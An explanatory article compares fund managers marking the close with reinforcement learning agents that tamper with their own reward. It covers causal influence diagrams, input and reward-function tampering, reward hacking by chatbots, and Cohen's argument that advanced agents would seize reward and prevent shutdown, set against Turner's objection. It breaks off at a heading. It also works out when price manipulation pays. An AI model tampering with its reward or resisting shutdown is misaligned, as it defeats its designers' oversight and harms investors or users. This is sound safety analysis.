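# Reward measured in prices and valuations the agent can influence

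## When an agent is scored on prices it can move

An agent's reward often depends on prices and valuations. A fund manager's bonus depends on the fund's return, and a program learning to trade is rewarded when its portfolio gains value. Both can earn more by choosing good investments, but they may also be able to earn more by moving the prices used to value those investments. Financial regulators have long treated some ways of moving a price as market manipulation. AI safety researchers study a similar problem called reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward.

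Suppose a mutual fund manager still has cash to spend ten minutes before the market closes on the last day of a quarter. The fund's quarterly return depends on its stocks' closing prices that day, and the financial press, rating firms and the manager's employer will all look at that return. Buying more of a stock the fund already owns may push up its closing price, which would also raise the value of the shares the fund bought months ago.

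### How a fund gets its value

The value at which a fund records a holding on a given date is called the holding's mark. The fund's net asset value, or NAV, is the total of its marks and cash minus what it owes. In an example from the SEC, the US securities regulator, a fund with $100 million of assets and $10 million of liabilities has a NAV of $90 million. NAV per share is NAV divided by the number of fund shares, so a fund with a NAV of $100 million and 10 million shares has a NAV per share of $10. American mutual funds generally have to calculate NAV at least once every business day. Investors who join or leave the fund that day pay or receive roughly the NAV per share, before fees.

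A fund's return is the difference between two such calculations, according to *Leaning for the Tape* (Carhart, Kaniel and colleagues, 2002), a study of fund prices around quarter-ends. A listed stock is normally valued at its closing price on its main exchange. In an example from the 1990s in Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, a fund values 1,000 IBM shares at $172,500 because the last trade was at 172½, even if IBM soon trades at 172.

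American exchanges now set the closing price in an auction just after the regular session. The auction collects buy and sell orders and finds the single price at which the most shares change hands. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) says its closing auction averages $18.9 billion a day, about 7% of the volume in the stocks it lists. After 3:50 p.m., the NYSE accepts limit-on-close orders, a standard type of closing order, only if they offset an imbalance between buyers and sellers. But a broker on the trading floor can add, change or cancel orders until the closing bell.

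### Why buying raises a price

Most exchanges run a limit order book, a queue of standing offers to buy and sell. *Order flow and price formation* (Lillo, 2021) describes how it works. The highest standing offer to buy is the bid, the lowest standing offer to sell is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. A buyer who wants to trade immediately pays the ask, so even a small purchase can raise the last recorded price if the previous trade was at the bid. A larger purchase takes all the shares offered at the ask and then more expensive ones.

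Price impact is the change in a price that one's own trading causes. Maitrier and Bouchaud (2025) write in *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* that "buyers push the price up and sellers push the price down". The reason prices rise after purchases is still disputed. Lillo lists three explanations. A trade may reveal private information, leading others to revise their estimates. The trader may have foreseen a rise that would have happened anyway. Or the flow of orders may move prices mechanically, whatever the traders' motives. A quarter-end buyer with no news about the company relies on the mechanical effect, and perhaps also on other traders being unable to tell that the buyer has no news.

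Part of an order's impact on the price is temporary and fades once the order is complete. The rest is permanent, and *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (Abbade and Costa, 2026) attributes it to the information in the trade. Empirical studies find that impact rises roughly with the square root of the share of daily volume traded, so an order four times as large moves the price about twice as far. By this rule, buying 1% of a day's volume in a stock with a daily volatility of 2% would raise the price by 0.1% to 0.2%.

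That effect is small, and it may be smaller still for large companies near the close. *Closing auction order impact* (Poser, 2024), an analysis for the NYSE, looked at big orders arriving in the last five minutes. On ordinary days, even the largest orders in large-company stocks moved the reference price by a median of 0.71 of the spread.

Even a small price increase can be worth causing if the fund already owns a lot of the stock. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fund holds a million shares of a thinly traded company at $20. In the last minutes of the quarter the manager buys 20,000 more, and the stock closes at $20.20. The original million shares add $200,000 to NAV. If the price is back at $20 the next morning, the fund has lost at most $4,000 on the new shares. The $200,000 gain has also disappeared, and the new quarter starts from an inflated base. The manager has moved return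 from the new quarter into the previous one, which is worth doing if bonuses and new investment depend on the previous quarter's figure.

### How reward works in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy so that behaviour that earned more reward becomes more likely. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the aim as a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards.

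Designers can calculate a trading agent's reward much as a fund manager calculates gains. *FinRL Contests* (Wang, Holzer and colleagues, 2025) describes trading contests in which the state includes the agent's cash, holdings and current prices, and an action is a number of shares to buy or sell. The basic reward is the change in total value, which is cash plus price times holdings. In the paper's worked example, the agent has $100,000 in cash and 10 shares at $200. It buys 5 more, and the price rises to $201. The agent now has $99,000 in cash and 15 shares worth $3,015, so its total has risen from $102,000 to $102,015 and the reward is 15. A sample training environment in *AlphaZeroBeta* (2026) is even closer to fund accounting, because its reward is the logarithm of the new net asset value divided by the old one, at closing prices.

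The reward is 15 whether good news or the agent's own purchase raised the price from $200 to $201. If the purchase raised it, $10 of the reward comes from shares the agent held before it traded.

### Score and target

An agent's score is the reported number that decides its pay or reward, such as the quarterly return or the 15 in the trading example. The score stands in for the target, which is what the designer wants increased, such as the wealth of the fund's investors. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction for RL between the observed reward, which the agent receives, and the intended reward, which encourages the task the designer had in mind.

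An agent can influence its score legitimately. Suppose a fund with a large stake persuades a company to close a factory that loses money. The company becomes more valuable and its stock price rises, so the score and the target both go up. A fund that buys a stock because its research shows the stock is undervalued also moves the price, this time towards a better estimate. Price impact by itself is therefore no sign of abuse. The quarter-end buyer differs from both funds because it neither improves the company nor moves the price towards a better estimate. The fund's investors as a group are no richer, and because people buy and sell fund shares at NAV, those who join that evening pay too much and those who leave receive too much.

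An honest purchase at 3:55 p.m. and a manipulative one can look identical. The SEC defines marking the close as attempting to influence a stock's closing price by trading at or near the close. Trading at that time is an offence only if that is its purpose, which Knowledge at Wharton notes is difficult to prove. Purpose is an even weaker guide with a trained program, which may have learned a profitable pattern of orders without anything a court would recognise as an intention.

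### Three routes to a higher score

An agent can raise its score without changing what the score is meant to measure. It can trade in the market that supplies the price, set the valuation itself, or influence whoever sets it.

A fund manager can raise the prices used to score the fund by trading just before the market closes. Carhart and colleagues found that equity funds did unusually well against the S&P 500 on the last day of a quarter and unusually badly the next day. They attribute at least part of this pattern to last-minute purchases of stocks the funds already held. They estimate that prices were inflated by about 0.5% a year for funds that hold large companies and by well over 2% for funds that hold small ones.

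In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) trained an RL agent in a simulated market for one asset. The agent had to start and finish with no holdings, so it could profit only from the way its own trades moved the price. The market had a built-in weakness that let a trader profit by buying slowly and selling quickly, because many small purchases raised the price by more than a few large sales of the same total lowered it. Without being given the market's equations, the agent learned trades with a positive expected profit when random price movements were moderate. When those movements were large, neither the agent nor a rival method that was given the form of the equations could find the opportunity. The experiment is evidence that trial and error can uncover such a weakness where one exists, but it doesn't show how common such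 weaknesses are in real markets. The reward was also in cash, so the agent profited by trading at prices it had moved, not from an inflated valuation of assets it still held.

An agent that chooses its own marks can change its score without trading. Some assets, such as a stake in a private company, have no market price, so the fund's board must by law set a fair value, an estimate of what the asset would fetch in an orderly sale. According to IDC's *Valuation*, a guide from a US association of fund directors, boards typically delegate the daily work and oversee it. If the delegate is the firm that manages the fund, the agent sets part of its own score. For example, if any figure between $9 million and $12 million is defensible for a private stake, moving the mark from $10 million to $12 million adds $2 million to NAV without any other trader having to agree.

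The software equivalent is an agent that can write to the place where its score is kept. Everitt and colleagues cite a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could in principle use the bug to set its score directly, though such an agent is so far hypothetical.

An agent can also sway the valuer, the person whose judgement sets the price. The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was a benchmark, a published rate used to settle contracts. Each day, a panel of banks estimated what they would have to pay to borrow, and an average of their estimates set the rate. British and American regulators found that derivatives traders at several banks had asked the colleagues who submitted the estimates to move them slightly up or down to benefit the traders' own positions. Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) point out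 in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* that the data behind a benchmark often come from parties with a reason to manipulate it.

Chatbots offer a milder AI example. Developers collect human ratings of answers, fit a reward model that predicts those ratings, and train the chatbot to score well with it. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the results include verbose, confident-sounding answers that earn high scores without being more helpful. Those scores come from a reward model standing in for human raters, whereas social media feeds may influence people directly. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that recommendation algorithms influence their users' emotional state and so collect more "likes". They would count this as reward tampering if it is true and if the feed is meant to serve useful content.

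### An error that depends on what the agent does

Every valuation contains some error. A thinly traded stock may have last traded at noon, so a fund's NAV at 4:00 uses a stale price. Outside speculators can exploit that error, which is unfair to long-term investors, but the manager did nothing that afternoon to cause it. A manager who buys the stock at 3:55, however, creates an error and chooses its size and direction.

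To see why the difference matters, write the score as the target plus an error. For any action a,

expected score(a) = expected target(a) + expected error(a).

If the expected error is the same for every action, the action with the best expected score also has the best expected target. Such noise makes pay partly random and slows learning, but it does not favour one action over another. If the expected error varies with the action, the action with the best expected score may not have the best expected target. Suppose careful research adds 1.0 to the target and nothing to the error, while late buying lowers the target by 0.1, a loss to investors, and adds 1.5 to the error. Late buying then scores 1.4 against 1.0 for research, and an agent that maximises its score will choose it, even if it understands that investors lose.

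Much of the research on trading agents assumes that the agent cannot move prices. In *Plan Before You Trade*, Go, Deb and Banerjee (2026) state the standard version, in which the agent is a price-taker and the probability of the market's next state does not depend on what the agent does, so P(next state | state, action) = P(next state | state). They consider this reasonable when trades are small relative to the available liquidity, but warn that it may break down for large or aggressive trades. Abbade and Costa complain that many earlier studies ignored price impact in training. The sample environment in *AlphaZeroBeta* reads closing prices from a table, so an agent trained in it cannot change them by buying and cannot learn to inflate them. The same agent could learn to do so if it kept learning in a live market with orders large enough to move prices.

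Collecting more data usually reduces noise because independent errors tend to cancel. This works poorly when the agent can influence the error, because more training also gives it more chances to discover what inflates the score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a related pattern in language models. As training against the reward model continues, the score keeps improving, but the answers become more useful at first and then less useful.

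## Tracing how an agent's actions reach its own score

Someone who suspects that an agent can influence its own score can start by diagramming how it might do so. AI safety researchers use a causal influence diagram, a graph of a decision problem in which arrows represent cause and effect. Before anyone trains an AI agent or hires a human manager, the diagram helps a designer find the variables that the agent or manager could benefit from controlling.

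### How to read a causal influence diagram

The diagram has three types of node. A square is a decision the agent makes, a diamond is something the agent tries to maximise (a utility node), and a circle is anything else that can vary (a chance node). A solid arrow means that one variable can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision (an information link) means that the agent knows the variable the arrow comes from when it chooses. The arrows never form a loop.

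*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve someone's fitness. The recommendation is the decision and fitness is the utility. Fitness also depends on how active the person is, but the program receives only a step count from a fitness tracker. In the diagram, solid arrows therefore run from the recommendation and activity to fitness, and from activity to the step count. A dotted arrow runs from the step count to the recommendation.

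An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its reward. On the diagram, this requires a directed path (a chain of arrows all pointing the same way) from the decision through the variable to a utility node. *Agent Incentives* (2021) introduced the term "instrumental control incentive" for this. The calorie program has no such incentive over activity, because no arrow leads from its recommendation to how much the person moves.

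The program might still gain from controlling activity if someone gave it the means. Everitt and colleagues (2019) published an earlier test that counted such cases as incentives. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) objects that this test overstates what shapes an agent's behaviour because it includes events the agent cannot bring about. The broader test is still useful for deciding what to protect. A fund manager would gain from controlling the data feed that supplies closing prices, so a designer should make sure the manager never gets access to it.

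A second rule applies to the step count, which affects fitness only through the program's own recommendation. Everitt and colleagues explain that the only reason to influence such a variable is to make it more informative, so the program could benefit from a better tracker but not from an inflated step count. Likewise, a manager who uses a price quote only to decide what to buy could benefit from a more informative quote but not from an inflated one. If the quote is also used to value the fund, it has a second path to the score, and inflating it can raise the score.

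An arrow means that one variable can affect another, but doesn't show whether it does or by how much. A path is therefore necessary for an incentive but not sufficient. For example, a small fund's orders have a path to the closing share price of a giant company, but the effect may be too small to matter. Missing arrows are also assumptions, and leaving out the arrow from the agent's orders to prices means assuming the agent is a price-taker.

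A path does not establish intention either. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention, which concerns the reasons an agent chose its policy, from a control incentive, which concerns whether the best policies would benefit from control. Both require the same kind of path, so a diagram can show that a trader had nothing to gain from moving a price. If the trader did have something to gain, the diagram cannot show that they were trying to move it.

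### Two kinds of reward tampering

Everitt and colleagues divide reward tampering into two kinds and illustrate both with a game in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designer intends the reward at each step to be the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there.

Reward-function tampering means improperly changing the rule that turns information about the world into a reward. In this version of the game, the rule has two adjustable settings, a and b:

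reward = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area).

The intended settings are a = 1 and b = −1, but the game starts with settings that reward rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the settings. The agent can also flip either setting between −1 and 1 by stepping on a particular square. An agent that maximises its reward will set both to 1 and collect everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it then receives 3 at each step, while the intended reward is −1.

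The designer assumed that the agent would not avoid the user or step on the reward settings. Everitt and colleagues define this kind of tampering as influencing the rule by breaking such assumptions. Identifying it therefore requires knowing how the agent moved, which squares hold the reward settings, and what the designer assumed about them.

An agent that tampers with the reward function's inputs falsifies the information the rule uses without changing the rule itself. In another version of the game, the agent sees only four squares at a time, and the rule counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area. The agent can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a certain square, which is like taping a small picture to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal. Some changes in the view are legitimate, such as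 those from the agent turning its head. The agent is tampering when it changes the relationship between the world and its view by more than the designer intended.

An agent can also earn undeserved reward without tampering with the rule or its inputs. If the rule mistakenly gives a high reward for some situation, the agent only has to create that situation. The reward is then a badly chosen proxy for the target, and researchers say the agent is gaming it. Usage varies, and Everitt and colleagues count input tampering as a special kind of gaming.

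### A closing price, a self-set mark and an appraisal

For a fund that values its holdings at closing prices, the manager's orders are the decision and the reported return is the utility. One path runs from the orders to the fund's holdings to the return, as when the manager buys a stock that later rises on good news. Another runs from the orders to the closing price to the return. If the fund is large enough to influence a company, a third runs from its votes to the company's profits, then to the closing price and the return. The closing price lies on both the second path, which is harmful, and the third, which is useful, so the test alone cannot separate them. The designer also has to check whether the path passes through something investors want, such as higher profits, before it reaches the price.

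Late buying to lift the closing price is input tampering in the strict sense. The manager's order leaves the NAV formula unchanged but distorts the closing price, which the formula uses as a measure of what the shares are worth. An honest purchase also moves the price, but its ordinary impact falls within the range a designer would expect.

Buying a fashionable stock that other investors have already bid up too far is a different problem. The closing price correctly records what they will pay, but the quarterly return is a poor proxy for the fund's long-term wealth. The simulated trader that Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo trained is another example. It moved the price, but the simulation correctly counted the cash it earned. Cash earned was a bad choice of reward if the designer wanted profit without manipulation.

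When a manager values a private holding, the mark is a decision with an arrow straight to the return. The asset's true worth reaches the mark only through an information link, because the manager knows something about that worth and may take it into account. Every path from the asset's worth to the return then runs through the manager's choice, so by the same rule as for the step count, the manager has no reason to make the asset more valuable. The problem is somewhat less severe in real funds, because an auditor can reject a mark that strays too far from the evidence, and an eventual sale replaces the mark with a price. Each of these adds a path from the asset's worth to the return that the manager's chosen mark doesn't block.

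Whether a high valuation is tampering depends on what the board assumed when it delegated the job. Any figure from $9 million to $12 million is defensible for the private stake, so a manager who always reports $12 million is exploiting a loose rule, which makes the reported value a poor proxy. A manager who reports $14 million violates the board's assumption, which is input tampering. If the fund uses a valuation model, entering unrealistic forecasts is also input tampering. Changing the model without justification, for example by discounting future income less heavily, is reward-function tampering.

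With an outside appraiser, the mark becomes a chance node. For an office building, one path runs from the manager's work to the rents, then to the appraiser's evidence and the mark. Other paths bypass the building. The manager can hide a tenant's plan to leave, which falsifies the appraiser's inputs. The manager can also hint that the appraiser's contract next year depends on this year's figure. This comes closer to reward-function tampering, because it changes how the appraiser turns evidence into a number. If the appraiser relies on last year's rents, however, the mark is a poor proxy, and a manager can get a flattering one by buying buildings whose tenants are about to leave, without influencing the appraiser.

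Hiring an appraiser can remove one of a manager's reasons to be honest. Everitt and colleagues point out that when an agent and its reward function use the same observations, the agent loses information it may need if it falsifies them. The agent avoids this loss when the two use different observations. For example, a manager who keeps an honest private estimate for deciding when to sell loses no information by misleading the appraiser.

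### Why the remedy depends on the type of problem

A better reward formula will not stop an agent from corrupting the numbers that go into it. Paying a manager on five-year returns instead of quarterly ones makes overpriced stocks less attractive, but the manager can still push up the closing price at the end of the five years with late purchases. A price feed that the manager cannot influence prevents this, but the manager can still do well for a quarter by holding overpriced stocks.

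*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) makes a similar distinction for AI systems. It uses "wireheading" to mean manipulating the measurement process and argues that the remedy is an architecture in which agents do not control their reward signals and cannot gain control of them. Such an architecture would not fix a measurement that works as designed but captures the objective poorly. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own proposals, which remove the incentive to tamper but leave open how to specify a good reward.

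### The argument that advanced agents would intervene

An incentive, however strong, affects only agents that respond to it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a proposal for personal AI assistants, notes that an incentive outside the agent's decision problem changes nothing, however it is described. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that sufficiently advanced agents would respond to the incentive to tamper with their reward.

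In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to an RL agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. In the distal model, reward equals the number on the box. In the proximal model, it equals the number the camera reads. Both models fit the agent's experience equally well until something comes between the box and the camera. If the agent holds a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera, its reward matches the number on the paper. This refutes the distal model, and the agent has found a way to raise its reward without improving the world.

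In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explained the argument's six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not consider the distal model vastly more plausible than the proximal one from the start.
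4. Experiments to tell the models apart are cheap.
5. Its range of possible actions is rich enough that taking over the world is probably possible.
6. It can probably beat less capable opponents in a contest that it is possible to win.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent tests the two models and adopts the proximal one. The other two imply that an agent planning for the long term would try to make it impossible for people to switch it off, because they would want to do so if it seized its own reward. In an article republished by The Decoder, a technology news site, Cohen and Hutter wrote that deploying such an agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

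The argument would not apply to some agents. For a chess program, "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on Earth that scores its games, so the third assumption fails and the program would never run the test. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards would give up too much reward by experimenting, so the fourth assumption fails. Cohen also designed an agent that violates the second assumption, but expects ordinary progress in RL to produce agents that satisfy it.

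An agent that manages a portfolio resembles the agent with the camera more than the chess program. Its rewards might depend on what its holdings are worth or only on the closing prices in its data feed. It has to model prices anyway, so the second explanation adds little complexity, and it can easily test between the two with a single purchase before the close. Cohen doubts that an agent too weak to take over the world would interfere with its reward, because people would shut it down if it did anything that looked bad. But a manipulative order can look like an honest one, so this deterrent is weaker in a market.

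### The objection that trained agents need not pursue reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that training an agent with reward does not necessarily make it want reward. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, and expects that RL will not usually produce agents whose main goal is reward.

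Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts trash in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations that led to it, which were about trash. When the robot later works out what the button does, its training has never strengthened thoughts about getting the button pressed. It can also foresee that if it pressed the button, it would reinforce button-pressing and put away less trash in future. A robot that cares about putting away trash therefore has a reason to leave the button alone.

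Turner argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward does not necessarily produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for whatever accompanies reward, such as reaching the bin. Evolution likewise selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that pursue fitness as their goal. Some theorems guarantee that RL will find the policy with the most reward, but Turner argues that their conditions fail in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

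Cohen discussed this objection on the podcast Hear This Idea. An agent facing a series of unfamiliar video games has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be trying to do. The agent can then interfere with that observation, whether or not we call it reward. Cohen also finds it implausible that an agent could maximise reward far better than any person without trying to.

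Cohen and Turner partly agree. Cohen accepts that a chess program would just pursue winning. Turner allows that training on many different tasks may strengthen thoughts about reward, although it also strengthens the skills that each task rewards. Turner later limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's policy directly and don't use a model of the world to plan. The essay also leaves open what happens when RL starts from a language model. Such a model has usually been trained on text about rewards, so it may already have thoughts about reward that RL can strengthen. Turner's objection is therefore strongest for agents with narrow training and weaker for the broadly capable planners that concern Cohen.

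A trading agent can learn to buy late without wanting reward. If it happens to buy more of a stock it already holds just before the close and its reward goes up, the reinforcement that Turner describes can turn such purchases into a habit, even if they aren't the agent's best option. In the experiment in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents with simulated internal needs relieved those needs and left their task unsolved, although solving it was optimal in every setting the researchers checked.

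Turner considers a similar accident, in which an AI hits the reward button while exploring early in training. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI can foresee what pressing it would do. A designer can do that in a simulation with fixed prices, but in a live market any order may move the price that determines the agent's reward.

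## Working out whether moving the price pays

Whether a manager benefits from inflating a closing price depends on how much reported gain a purchase brings for each dollar it costs, and on how the loss that follows affects the reward.

### The price of a reported gain

Suppose the fund that holds a million shares at $20 also has $1 million in cash. The manager buys 20,000 more shares just before the last close of the quarter, and the price climbs steadily from $20 to $20.20 as the order fills. The fund pays an average of $20.10 a share, or $402,000 in total. The price falls back to $20 overnight.

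| | Shares | Price | Value of shares | Cash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | 1,000,000 | $20.00 | $20,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $21,000,000 |
| At the close | 1,020,000 | $20.20 | $20,604,000 | $598,000 | $21,202,000 |
| The next morning | 1,020,000 | $20.00 | $20,400,000 | $598,000 | $20,998,000 |

The fund reports a gain of $202,000, almost 1% of its value. But it actually lost $2,000, because it overpaid by an average of ten cents on each of the 20,000 new shares.

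To generalise, let H be the number of shares the fund already holds, q the number it buys, and L the amount by which each share bought raises the price (here a thousandth of a cent). The close rises by Lq, which adds LHq to the value of the old shares. The new shares cost Lq/2 more than the starting price on average, but the fund marks them at Lq more, which adds another Lq²/2. Therefore

reported gain = L(Hq + q²/2)

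real loss = Lq²/2.

Each dollar lost produces 1 + 2H/q dollars of reported gain, which is $101 in the example. This ratio doesn't depend on L, so it is the same for liquid and illiquid stocks. The ratio is higher for smaller purchases. Buying only 2,000 shares would add $20,020 to the reported value at a real cost of $20.

The formula assumes that impact is linear and fully reverses. If impact followed the square-root rule, the same 20-cent rise would produce about $75 of reported gain per dollar lost. In a closing auction every buyer pays the final price, so the fund would report a $200,000 gain and lose $4,000, or $50 of gain per dollar lost. In all three cases the loss is small relative to the reported gain because the fund overpays on 20,000 shares but marks up a million.

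### The bill arrives next quarter

The fund starts the new quarter with 1,020,000 shares marked at $20.20. When the price returns to $20, it reports a loss of $204,000. Over the two quarters it reports a loss of $2,000, equal to its actual loss. An agent that receives a fixed share of every reported gain and gives up the same share of every reported loss would therefore do better to leave the price alone, provided it stays long enough for the loss to count against it.

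The gain is harder to repeat. At the end of the second quarter, the manager would have to buy about 19,800 shares just to cancel the $204,000 loss. Reporting another gain of $202,000 would mean buying about 39,000 shares for nearly $790,000, but the fund has only $598,000 in cash.

*Smart fund managers?* (Bernhardt and Davies, 2009) models a fund manager who inflates returns by distorting prices at the end of each quarter. The inflated returns attract new investors, whose money can make up the deficit this leaves and lets the manager distort prices more at the next quarter-end. But each later quarter then starts with a larger deficit.

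The new money can leave the fund's existing investors better off. If new investors put in $2 million at the inflated value and the fund keeps it in cash, their stake is worth about $1,982,400 once the price falls back. Their $17,600 loss covers the $2,000 real loss and leaves the existing investors $15,600 ahead. In *Hedge Fund Return Misreporting*, Jylhä (2011) identifies this transfer from new to existing investors as a motive for misreporting returns, along with the hope of attracting more money later.

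### Rewards that make it worthwhile

Write R(s) for the reward an agent gets for a score of s. Moving the price adds g to this period's score and takes g + c from the next, where c is the real loss. If s₁ and s₂ are the scores the agent would otherwise get, this pays when

R(s₁ + g) − R(s₁) > R(s₂) − R(s₂ − g − c).

With a linear reward the right side is always larger, because of c. With other rewards the left side can be larger.

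A threshold is the simplest case. A manager might earn a $50,000 bonus for any quarter in which the fund returns at least 2%. On the last afternoon the fund stands at 1.5%, and the purchase lifts it to almost 2.5%. The fund starts the next quarter about one percentage point behind, but the manager loses no bonus if the fund would have missed 2% that quarter anyway or cleared it easily. Traders who borrow also face a threshold, because lenders may force them to sell if their holdings fall too far in value. *Outsized Arbitrage* (Makarov, 2020) studies an arbitrageur, a trader who bets that a mispriced asset will return to its proper value. Such a trader can survive a period of low valuations by buying more of an illiquid asset to prop up its price.

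A convex reward has the same effect without a sharp cut-off. If c is small enough to ignore, moving the price is worthwhile whenever this quarter's inflated score would be higher than next quarter's score if the price were left alone. Fund managers face this kind of reward when top-ranked funds draw most of the new money, and Carhart and colleagues found that price inflation varied across funds in line with that incentive.

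Fees that the manager never has to return are convex too. A manager who takes 20% of each quarter's gains would collect $40,400 on the reported $202,000 and would owe nothing when the next quarter's loss appeared. Some contracts include a high-water mark, which means the manager earns no further fees until the fund passes its previous peak. The $40,400 then becomes an advance on future fees, but the manager still keeps it if the fund never recovers.

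Even a linear bonus rewards the purchase if the chance that the manager will leave before the $204,000 loss counts is greater than 2,000/204,000, or about 1%.

Reinforcement learning often uses a discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the weight of each later reward. Tsaknaki and colleagues used a factor of 0.99 per step. At that rate, if an agent rewarded with changes in the fund's value bought the original 20,000 shares and the price fell back in the next step, it would count the later loss as $201,960 and come out $40 ahead. It would do best by buying about 10,200 shares, for a discounted gain of about $510. With a factor of 0.95, buying 20,000 shares would put it $8,200 ahead.

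The effect is far larger if a training episode ends at the mark. When the reward at each step is the undiscounted change in total value, the rewards add up to the final value minus the starting value. An agent that buys just before the final mark therefore keeps the whole $202,000, because the fall to $20 happens after the episode ends. Making the agent end each episode with no holdings, as Tsaknaki and colleagues did, removes this source of reward.

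### How much a manager would buy

Most managers care about both the next report and the fund's eventual value. Bhattacharyya and Nanda (2005), in *Marking to Market, Trading Activity and Mutual Fund Performance*, model a manager who puts a weight w on the fund's NAV at an interim date and 1 − w on its final value. They argue that w would be above zero because fees depend on current assets, good returns attract money, and the manager may not stay until the end.

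In their model every order executes at a single price, as in a closing auction. A manager who knows nothing special about the company and buys x shares gains wLHx through the NAV and loses (1 − w)Lx² through the final value. The best choice is

x = (H/2) × w/(1 − w).

A manager who holds a million shares and gives NAV a 10% weight would buy about 55,600 more. A weight just under 4% is enough to justify buying the 20,000 shares in the example.

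L has dropped out again, so the manager buys the same number of shares however liquid the stock is, but the benefit from buying them is proportional to L. Any fixed cost, such as the risk of a fine, would therefore steer the manager towards illiquid stocks. This fits the finding in *Portfolio pumping* (Gallagher, Gardner and Swan, 2009) that, on the last day of a quarter, active managers tended to buy illiquid stocks in which they already had overweight positions.

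Bhattacharyya and Nanda argue that the practice would persist even if other traders saw it coming. If the traders who set prices allow for the fund's usual quarter-end buying, the fund's NAV will suffer when its manager holds back, so even a manager who would rather not take part has a reason to buy.

Setting w to zero may not be the answer either. Some investors will need their money early and redeem at the interim NAV, so they want a manager who takes it into account. Bhattacharyya and Nanda (2013) conclude in *Portfolio Pumping, Trading Activity and Fund Performance*, the published version of the model, that pay based on NAV may still be optimal, although it leads to excessive trading and hurts long-term performance.

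### When trading alone can profit

So far the benefit has come from something other than the trades, such as a bonus, a fee or a loan that stays open. A trader might also hope to profit from the trades themselves, by pushing a price up and selling at the top. Huberman and Stanzl (2004) worked out when this is possible in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*. They define "price manipulation" as a round trip, buying and selling equal numbers of shares, that has a positive expected profit for a trader with no inside knowledge. If the market responds to orders in the same way at all times, such profits are impossible only if permanent impact is linear, so that an order twice as large permanently moves the price twice as far. Temporary impact can take many other shapes.

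An invented example shows why. An order for one share of a $20 stock permanently moves the price by 1 cent, but an order for 100 shares moves it by only 10 cents, as a square-root rule would imply. A trader buys 100 shares one at a time, which takes the price to $21 and costs $2,050.50. The trader then sells all 100 in a single order at $20.90 and makes $39.50. If impact were linear at 1 cent a share, that sale would push the price back to $20, and the trader would lose $50.50.

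*A Stochastic Thermodynamics Approach to Price Impact and Round-Trip Arbitrage* (2025) has a short proof that linear permanent impact cancels out. If each share traded moves the price permanently by λ, then over any series of trades this impact costs the trader

λ × (final holding² − initial holding²)/2.

In a round trip the trader starts and ends with nothing, so this is zero and only the ordinary costs of trading remain.

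With linear impact, a trader can still profit from moving the price if the market becomes more liquid over time. In an example from Huberman and Stanzl, a stock starts at $10, and each share bought raises its price by $1 in the first two periods. In the third period, trades have no effect on the price. A trader who buys two shares at $12, buys two more at $14 and then sells all four at $14 makes $4. Buying q shares in each of the first two periods makes q² dollars, so doubling the trade quadruples the profit, and a trader would want to buy without limit.

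It is unclear how far real markets allow this. Measured impact is not linear, but much of it is temporary. Huberman and Stanzl note that some empirical studies, read literally, imply that manipulation is feasible, but that those studies may have treated temporary impact as permanent or overlooked changes in liquidity. Theoretical results also differ. *A Generalized Langevin Model of Latent Liquidity and Concave Price Impact* (2026) describes a market in which large orders have proportionally less impact than small ones, yet no round trip has a positive expected profit, at least when costs are measured in log prices. The paper contrasts this with a 2010 model by Jim Gatheral, in which non-linear impact that decays exponentially permits manipulation.

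A market that passes Huberman and Stanzl's test can still have closing prices that are easy to inflate. In the fund example, impact is linear and disappears overnight, so the manager could not profit from a round trip, but the purchase still adds $202,000 to the reported value. The purchase would not count as manipulation under Huberman and Stanzl's definition, but it would under the one Pirrong (2017) proposes in *The Economics of Commodity Market Manipulation*, which covers any intentional conduct that makes prices diverge from their competitive level.

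### The claim that manipulation deters itself

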